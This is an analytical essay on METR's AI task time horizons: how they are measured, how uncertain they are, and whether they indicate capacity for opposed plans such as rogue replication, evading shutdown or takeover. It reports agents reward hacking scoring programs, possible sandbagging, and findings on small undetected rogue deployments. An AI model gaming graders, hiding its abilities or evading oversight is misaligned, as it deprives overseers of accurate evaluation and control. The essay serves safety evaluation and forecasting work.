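# Whether benchmark task horizons measure the capacity for adversarial, open-world plans

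## What a task horizon measures, and what an opposed plan demands

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Almost all published horizons come from self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. Researchers disagree about whether these figures are any evidence of how well an AI system could carry out a plan in the open world against people trying to stop it.

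METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted one scale for both GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and the agents of 2025. Ordinary benchmarks stop distinguishing between new systems within a year or two, and scores on one can't be converted into scores on another. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and their chart of that trend became probably the most widely shared picture in AI. They wanted the scale partly for safety reasons, and the paper opens with the possibility that capable systems might develop weapons autonomously, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. The extreme case is an attempt by AI systems to take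 power from people who resist, and it is why the meaning of the number matters outside the software industry.

### From timed humans to a horizon

The first version of the measurement used 170 tasks from three collections. METR wrote 66 of them itself, single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds, and named the set Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that run from one minute to thirty hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores all of them. Five examples from Kwa and colleagues give an idea of the range:

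| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and repair an error in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation |
| 56 minutes | Infer from examples how one data format maps onto another, and write a script that converts it |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator thirty times faster and keeps every function intact |

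METR measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and timing them. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. The 2025 suite uses more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, by people with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no baseline.

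A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the ordinary average would be two and a half). The geometric mean suits human times because they vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

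An AI agent, meaning a model together with its harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), then attempts every task several times, typically eight. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark from human performance. The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

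Here p is the probability that the agent passes a given task, and t is the length of that task in human time. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent has a one-half chance of passing, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. The fit uses the values of h and β that make each agent's observed passes and failures as probable as possible. Each task gets less weight if it comes from a large family of similar tasks.

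Suppose an agent passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 4-hour tasks. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the horizon h is midway between 15 and 240 minutes on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 15 × 240, or 60 minutes. The slope β is 1. The same curve gives a success rate of about 11% on 8-hour tasks and 98% on 1-minute tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real agents behave roughly like this one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the horizon shrinks further as the required success rate approaches 100%.

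### What a horizon is not

The hours in a task horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current measurements. A 16-hour horizon does not mean, as people often assume, that an AI system can work alone for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

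The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent will succeed half the time on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it passed every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do at all, and only partly luck on a given run. Someone who knows only a plan's length can't tell which of these three groups it would fall into.

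Task horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them. METR's baseliners have not worked on the codebase before and have no colleagues to ask, and METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours. It chose this measure because the AI agent also starts without inside knowledge, and a task that relied on such knowledge would test briefing as much as skill. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix real issues in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers who knew the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. On that evidence, somebody who knows the system could finish what METR calls a two-hour task in 7 to 24 minutes. In a contest with an organisation, the defenders often know the system, so it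 is not obvious that contractor time is the right measure there.

Humans often fail these tasks too. Of the 558 human baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 suite, 286 (51%) succeeded. A person graded in the same way as the agents would therefore also have a finite horizon, and not necessarily a long one. An AI system's eight-hour horizon does not imply that skilled people reliably complete the eight-hour tasks that the system fails. The human failures also mean that METR's task lengths come only from successful attempts. I discuss how this selection affects the horizons with the error estimates below.

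### The current figures and how firm they are

In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It re-measured 14 models, among them these:

| System | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
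| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes and made every curve a little too shallow. A strong system passes tasks nearly as long as the longest in the suite, so few failures constrain its curve at long task lengths, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about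 4.9 hours, compared with 5.3 in the January table.

Horizon estimates become less certain near the top of the range, as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows. Its corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In its March post, METR re-estimated the model's horizon using several defensible alternative methods. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on the five RE-Bench problems still in the suite. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.) Fitting other reasonable curves cut the estimate by up to 35%.

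In one of these tests, METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes in the model's record into a success. Although this improved the record, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. On a logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is extremely unlikely, so a few careless mistakes flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve extends further toward long tasks. The 80% horizon moved the other way and nearly doubled, to over two hours. Some of the gap between the two published figures therefore comes from the curve's shape.

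More data on long tasks would help most. Of the 228 tasks, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than thirty. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The other 26 times are estimates, and METR reckons that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported the result as roughly 16 hours. That figure is better read as a sign that the model had reached the limit of what the suite can measure than as a measurement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the suite could still measure horizons at 80% or 95% success. This seems right, since Naam, in *The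 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes much longer tasks than the old one, along with more open-ended work on which the models did less well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks of about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those two figures are third-hand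 and have no error bars. If they are correct, the May figure no longer describes the frontier. But the increase from 16 hours to a working week reflects both progress in the models and a change of tasks, and the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by half through changes to the tasks and test software alone.

Nine days later, an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. METR's fit treats each task's length as exactly known. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because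 a task that defeats many people is harder than the times of the few who finished it suggest. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant.

METR's own adjustment for noise in task lengths would change the horizon in the opposite direction. The longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, and METR calculated that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though it warned against relying on that figure. The two adjustments correct different errors, and nobody appears to have combined them. For now, it seems fair to treat any horizon above a few hours as uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction, and the growth rate as considerably better established. The growth rate could still be wrong if stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test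 for this without more data from METR. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly to the baseliners, whom he calls a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

### When the agent cheats

Agents sometimes reach a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to re-score them. METR also removed or rewrote some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they were too easy to pass this way.

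How the evaluator scores cheating can matter more than any of the statistical choices above. Suppose the invented agent, with its 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, now passes 50 of 100 attempts at 4-hour tasks, but cheats in 30 of those passes. The same runs give a horizon of 4 hours if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as passes, 1 hour if they count as failures, and about 80 minutes if the evaluator discards them, which leaves 20 passes in 70 attempts.

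Whether to count the cheating runs as failures depends on how the measurement will be used. An employer who wants working code should count them as failures. Someone worried about AI systems evading controls has less reason to, because finding a loophole in a scoring program is itself a capability, and one more relevant to that worry than writing fast graphics code. But the scoring program did not notice, adapt or retaliate, so even counting these runs as successes would provide little evidence about success against a person who does.

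### Four features of an opposed plan

An adversarial open-world plan is carried out in an unbounded real setting, with incomplete information, while other agents try to stop it. A hostile bid for a listed company is a lawful example, and it differs from the eight-hour graphics-processor task in the table in four ways.

**Underspecified goal.** A goal is underspecified when its success conditions are not fully stated, so the agent must infer them or ask. The programming task states that the code must run thirty times faster and keep all its functions. A bidder wants control of the company on acceptable terms, but has to work out during the bid which terms are acceptable, and may have to do so more than once.

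**Partial observability.** Unlike the programmer, who can open every relevant file, the bidder cannot see the price at which other shareholders would sell or what defences the board has prepared. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and noticed that, even without an opponent, agents seemed to struggle where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for the relevant information.

**Irreversible steps.** A programmer can rewrite code that fails a test and run it again, but a bidder who has announced an offer cannot make it secret again. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in task horizons to agents adapting better to their mistakes. In their sample of failed runs, GPT-4 got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, and o1, a later OpenAI model, in 2 of 32. Recovering from mistakes helps much less when the first serious one ends the plan.

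Unlike the graphics processor in the programmer's task, the board, a rival bidder and possibly a regulator care whether the plan succeeds, and they change their behaviour in response to what they see. METR's 2025 suite included five tasks that require code robust to an adversary, but none in which the agent deals with another autonomous agent. METR itself lists this among several differences between its tasks and real work.

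These features are matters of degree, and a task can have some without the others. Chess has an opponent and irreversible moves, but both players see the whole board and know what counts as winning. Surgery has irreversible steps and hidden facts, but no opponent. Researchers can therefore add one feature at a time and measure its effect on performance. Such results call for caution, though, because the features probably make one another harder to handle. An opponent can hide facts on purpose, and when steps are irreversible, an agent cannot safely discover hidden facts by trial and error.

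Opposition also makes the formula hard to apply, because the curve requires a task length, t, that stays the same whoever attempts the task. How long a hostile bid takes, and whether it succeeds, depends on how well the board resists. One could take the geometric mean of how long successful bids took, but the result would describe past bidders against past boards. Unlike a chess rating system, the formula has no term for the opponent's strength.

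### External validity

External validity is how far a result on test tasks holds for other tasks. A time horizon study gives two separate results, the level (this system can do eight-hour tasks) and the trend (the length doubles every so many months), and either might hold outside the test.

Several checks by Kwa and colleagues provide fairly good evidence for the trend within software. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects, horizons also grew exponentially, and faster, doubling in about 70 days. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved no more slowly on them. METR later found similar exponential growth in other domains. The length of the horizon carries over to other tasks much less well than its growth does. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and Naam argues from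 records at OpenAI and Google that the 80% horizon in the companies' own research is only minutes long. Whether a particular system could carry out a particular plan this year depends on the current length of its horizon, rather than the growth trend.

Across the 2025 suite, human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates, a strong relationship for so crude a measure. The agreement with SWE-bench Verified suggests that this is not peculiar to METR's own tasks. As a verdict on the measurement, then, Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten human survival. His objection is stronger against using horizons to forecast plans that people oppose. SWE-bench Verified consists of issues that its makers selected for being well specified and automatically checkable,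 and nobody was working against the software repairs at METR. Because none of these checks involved an opponent, any inference from a software horizon to a plan that people resist has to rest on argument or on other kinds of experiment.

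## How evaluators and forecasters argue from horizons to dangerous plans

The argument is older than METR's measurements. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed ranking AI systems by the human working time they can match. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that equals people across most intellectual work, and Ngo wanted a continuous scale instead of a single threshold. He called a system a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has time *t* for the task. The definition sets no time limit for the system.

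On this scale, a 1-second AGI answers trivia questions and recognises objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI sits exams and writes short articles, and a 1-day AGI negotiates business deals. A 1-month AGI can carry out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. Ngo thought that a 1-year AGI would beat people at nearly everything, because longer projects almost always break down into parts that people can finish without understanding the whole. He chose time as the scale mainly because staying coherent over long periods is hard, even for people. He argued that it is harder for language models because a long run takes them further from their training data.

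A commenter objected that tasks that take a person a month have little in common. Summarising a 10,000-page book might soon be easy for an AI system, while original research on a new kind of laser sensor might stay out of reach. Ngo conceded that AI systems would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected them to do so over a shorter period than someone without his framework would predict. Every inference from a horizon to an untested task depends on some version of that expectation.

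Ngo applied it with exceptions. He expected that by the end of 2025 AI systems would beat any individual human at writing down multi-step plans in many fields, and would pass an early test of autonomous replication. But he predicted that they would not manage to copy themselves out of secure servers or avoid detection by cloud companies looking for them.

METR's marker for danger, a horizon of one month (167 working hours), comes partly from this scale. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to one month because of what Ngo had written about 1-month AGI, and because new employees start to be useful after about a month, once they have learned how their company works. They "cannot rule out" that a system with this horizon, even at 50% reliability, could cause catastrophic harm. They added that a system with a one-month horizon on software tasks falls short of a 1-month AGI, which would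 need the same ability in most fields. Their central estimate for reaching the marker was mid-2029, or about 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. If the third-hand reports of a working-week horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time are right, the marker is now two doublings, or roughly seven months, away.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling out a plan means concluding from a short horizon that a system cannot carry it out, while ruling one in means concluding from a long horizon that it can. These inferences are easy to confuse, but they require different assumptions. Suppose skilled people would need time *t* for the plan. Ruling it out requires the plan to be at least as hard for the system as benchmark tasks of length *t*, so that the system's success rate on those tasks is an upper bound on its chance of carrying out the plan. Ruling it in requires the plan to be no harder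 than those tasks, so that the same rate is a lower bound.

With the slope of 1 used in the earlier example, a system with a one-hour horizon passes about 2.4% of benchmark tasks that take skilled people 40 hours. If a plan would also take them 40 hours, but opposition makes it as hard as a 400-hour benchmark task, the system's chance of success falls to about 0.25%, which strengthens the case for ruling the plan out. A system with a 160-hour horizon passes 80% of 40-hour tasks, which seems to support ruling the plan in, but the same tenfold penalty for opposition lowers its chance of success to 29%.

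Evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do weakens the case that those systems could carry out dangerous plans and strengthens the case that they couldn't. This matters for the whole dispute because most of the known differences between benchmark tasks and plans that face opposition seem likely to make the plans harder.

The argument that a system's horizon is too short for a dangerous plan can still be wrong. Some work takes people a long time for reasons that hardly affect a machine, such as the amount of reading. Nobody has timed a takeover, so the plan's length is a guess, and a system might find a much shorter route than the evaluator imagined. The measured horizon might also be too low, because the evaluator used a poor harness or because the system hid what it could do. Even a system judged incapable may have a small chance of success, and a 2.4% chance, negligible for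 a programming job, would matter if success meant catastrophe.

### METR's verdicts on three OpenAI models

METR has used horizons mainly to rule out dangerous capabilities. Its evaluations of GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) focused on two threat models, or ways harm could come about. In AI R&D automation, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise cause capabilities to grow rapidly. In rogue replication, they acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR regards both as precursors to a takeover, and thinks the risk of takeover is probably low while AI systems can do neither. It acknowledges other paths, including sabotage inside AI companies, which it assessed for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

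METR concluded that further incremental development of GPT-5 was unlikely to produce either precursor. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that the evaluators did not rely on the horizon alone. They used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model.

METR explained its full reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, it resampled its data many times and extrapolated each sample at that sample's own growth rate. It started the extrapolation before the model's release date, since OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally. The 97.5th percentile of the results gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April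 2026. METR believed that most reasonable variants of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, about seven times the measured horizon, and judged that even 20 hours was less than either threat model requires. Counting cheating runs as successes raised the measured horizon only to 3 hours 50 minutes, so the dispute over scoring did not change the conclusion.

To get from 20 hours to "not dangerous", METR explicitly treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well in practice. In its experience, agents that solved hour-long programming tasks still made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. For rogue replication, METR added that agents would need to be far more reliable, in much more complex operations, to avoid law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams. For AI R&D, it argued separately that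 checking and correcting AI-written code in detail takes, at least in some areas, more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would need agents that work with almost no supervision.

I find the upper-bound premise plausible, more so for an opposed plan than for ordinary work. But METR's evidence for it comes from vending machines, parties and programmers' productivity, none of which involved a determined opponent. METR expects opponents to add difficulty but did not measure how much. The verdict also depends on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that OpenAI had not suppressed the model's abilities and had shared any technique known to improve its performance drastically. METR also assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend.

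The margin did not last long. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, but by May 2026 METR's chart showed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. That was above the projected worst case for OpenAI and close to the level METR had called insufficient.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could no longer base its conclusion on the time horizon. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and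 would not make fully automated AI R&D possible.

METR still said that the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models was limited more by their capabilities than by their alignment (whether their aims match their developers' intentions), but its grounds had become less direct. An argument from scores and trends shows that a model is roughly as capable as its contemporaries, which is reassuring only if there is other evidence that those contemporaries are safe.

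METR had published evidence on that question in May 2026, a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on eight open-ended challenge tasks, several benchmarks, and access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Where progress is easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

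This kind of argument is better for ruling out dangerous plans, because METR looked for the abilities an agent needs to carry out a plan that others are trying to stop. It also implies that task length alone no longer rules out much, since agents already finish some projects that take people weeks. The guidance now on METR's site, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, focuses on incidents inside AI companies, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up AI research.

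### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters use horizons to argue in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses them to forecast the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system that can take over an AI company's programming. In a passage that Witkin quotes, the group has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

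Such a forecast needs a current horizon, a doubling time, a required horizon at which the system counts as an automated coder, and an assumption about whether doublings speed up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current horizon is 16 hours, the required horizon is 2,048 hours (about a working year) and the doubling time is four months. The horizon must double seven times, so the automated coder arrives in 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in 21 months. If each takes 10% more, it arrives in 38 months.

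Forecasters account for the gap between benchmark tasks and real programming by adjusting the horizon they require. A forecaster who thinks real work is much harder might require a benchmark horizon eight times longer, which means three more doublings. That adds 12 months if each doubling takes four months, but only 5 if doublings are speeding up and 26 if they are slowing down. In the forecast published with *AI 2027*, AI Futures also used a second method, estimating when AI systems would reach the top of RE-Bench and then adding time for what that benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and work without ready-made feedback.

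There is a reasonable argument that doublings should speed up. A true AGI could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many of them fit into 40 months in the example above. But in a January 2026 post for METR, one of the horizon paper's main authors pointed out that there is little data on how strong this effect is. In AI Futures' model, he wrote, changing a single parameter for the effect can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

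Despite this uncertainty, AI Futures relies on less generalisation than someone who infers a capacity for takeover directly from METR's chart. It uses software horizons to forecast programming ability, which is close to what METR measures. In the forecast, dangerous abilities come later, from the research that automated programmers would accelerate. Horizons cannot settle whether faster programming would produce those abilities as quickly as AI Futures predicts.

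### Conditions that name no duration

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, describes the systems to worry about by three properties, none of which involves a time scale. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that the models used in planning represent reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.

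A long software horizon is fairly good evidence of one of Carlsmith's conditions, agentic planning, in a restricted setting. It is also fairly good evidence of part of another, advanced capability, since the suite includes cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It is little evidence of skill at persuasion or political strategy, and it doesn't measure strategic awareness, because a data-conversion task doesn't require understanding who holds power. A system with a short horizon could still have advanced capability, since it might be better than any human at persuasion while failing at day-long programming projects. Carlsmith's conditions are harder to measure than a horizon, but they cover abilities that a horizon can miss.

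### The critics and METR's reply

Most published criticism of METR's chart is aimed at ruling in, or inferring from a long horizon that a system is dangerous. Witkin argues that AI companies' training data probably contains many of the tasks. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could confirm were in the 2025 suite, METR rated eleven as having public solutions and another ten as being public themselves. He also complains that METR paid its baseliners by the hour, which rewards slowness, although they could earn bonuses for finishing quickly. Memorised solutions and slow baseliners would both make horizons too long. That would seriously weaken an inference of danger from a long horizon, but not METR's use of a short one as a ceiling.

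The same goes for much of what Gary Marcus says. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised the test's design a year earlier, but in May 2026 Marcus accepted the graph for the sake of argument and criticised the conclusions people drew from it. He wrote that a test of software development at 50% success is not evidence of reliable performance or general intelligence. He also compared extrapolating the curve to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling it until college. This is a fair warning about projected dates in the 2030s, but it has less force against METR's six-month projection, where growth slower than the trend would only have added to the safety margin.

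Small samples are a different problem because they can make a model's horizon look too long or too short. Critics have noted that the 2025 suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons rose that year. One or two extra passes or unlucky failures could noticeably change a model's horizon.

The reply in the January post for METR concedes much of this. Its author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then listed at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He accepted that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He noted that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real performance. He was also wary of reading much into horizons of months or years, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most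 months-long human work involves other people. He defended the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six or seven months, and the date of about 2030 that it implied for a one-month horizon. He considered these more important than the value for any particular model.

The January 2026 revision of the suite offers some support for this. It changed some models' horizons by more than half, but the new doubling time stayed within the old confidence interval. METR (2026) cautioned that the old and new suites share many tasks, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

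Arguing that the trend's slope is reliable helps forecasters more than evaluators. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model can do, which can't be determined from a trend through many models. In November 2025, METR could tolerate a twofold error in a single horizon because its margin was sevenfold. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how cheating was scored, which put it either far below the one-month marker or well above it.

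## From a fifty-percent horizon to a plan that must work the first time

Both estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are for tasks that the model completes half the time. That rate may be good enough for programming work that someone will test and can send back. A one-shot plan, which can't be retried, usually needs a higher success rate. The relevant figure would be a high-reliability horizon, the length of task that a system completes 90% or 99% of the time. No one has measured a 99% horizon for any model. Researchers have to extrapolate it from results at lower success rates, and the answer depends on the shape of the curve they assume.

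### A half-life for AI agents

The simplest curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. An agent with an even chance of finishing a task of length h then has a one-in-four chance of finishing a task twice as long, because it has to get through two such stretches in a row. In general,

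p = 2^(−t/h)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Solving for the length gives t = h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is about a third of h, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a sixty-ninth. Going from 99% to 99.9% divides the length by ten again.

Ord explains that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. The formula gives the same answer whether one divides an hour's work into six pieces or sixty. It fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter fewer. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be a third of its 50% horizon. The actual figure was a quarter, a difference Ord considered within the noise. He took the fit as a hint that agents were not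 very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

If Ord's formula holds, high reliability still comes, but later. He calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

### Hazards that fall

METR's logistic curve has a heavier tail, meaning that it predicts more successes on very long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the task length for any success rate as

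t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β is the slope, as before. With a slope of 1, the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of h. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, made this extrapolation in 2025 for models that then had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and got a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of Ord's:

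p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant hazard rate was probably wrong. He noted that k had stayed close to 0.6 over the years, while the overall hazard rate had fallen.

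To compare the three curves, suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the published values for Claude Mythos Preview. Those two numbers fix the logistic slope at about 0.84. The other two curves use only the 50% horizon, and the Weibull curve also sets k to 0.6. The last column is for METR's one-month marker of 167 working hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task | Success on a 167-hour task |
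|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min | 14 minutes | 18% | 0.07% |
| METR's logistic | 3 h 6 min | 4 minutes | 32% | 12% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 50 seconds | 30% | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has tested any of the curves at 99%, and both 40 and 167 hours are longer than METR's longest tasks. The results are also sensitive to the inputs. If the 80% horizon were 4 hours, the logistic curve would give a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes instead of 4 minutes.

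All three curves imply that a system with a 16-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that take people 15 minutes or less. The curves differ far more on long tasks. For a month-long task, the constant hazard rate in Ord's original formula gives about a 1 in 1,400 chance of success, while METR's logistic curve gives 1 in 8. An evaluator who wants to rule out a month-long plan could therefore make a strong case with Ord's formula but hardly any with METR's curve, even though both start from the same 16-hour horizon.

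The data do not settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord leaned slightly toward the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism. He reported that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as METR's curve predicts, a wider gap than in the table. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

A falling hazard rate across a whole suite also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail per hour as it gets further into a particular plan. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half the tasks in a suite and 64 hours on the other half. It passes 45% of the 16-hour tasks and 36% of the 32-hour tasks. If its hazard rate were constant across the suite, a 45% pass rate at 16 hours would drop to 20% at 32 hours. The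 hazard rate seems to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. The agent has a 0.4% chance of completing a 32-hour plan of the hard kind.

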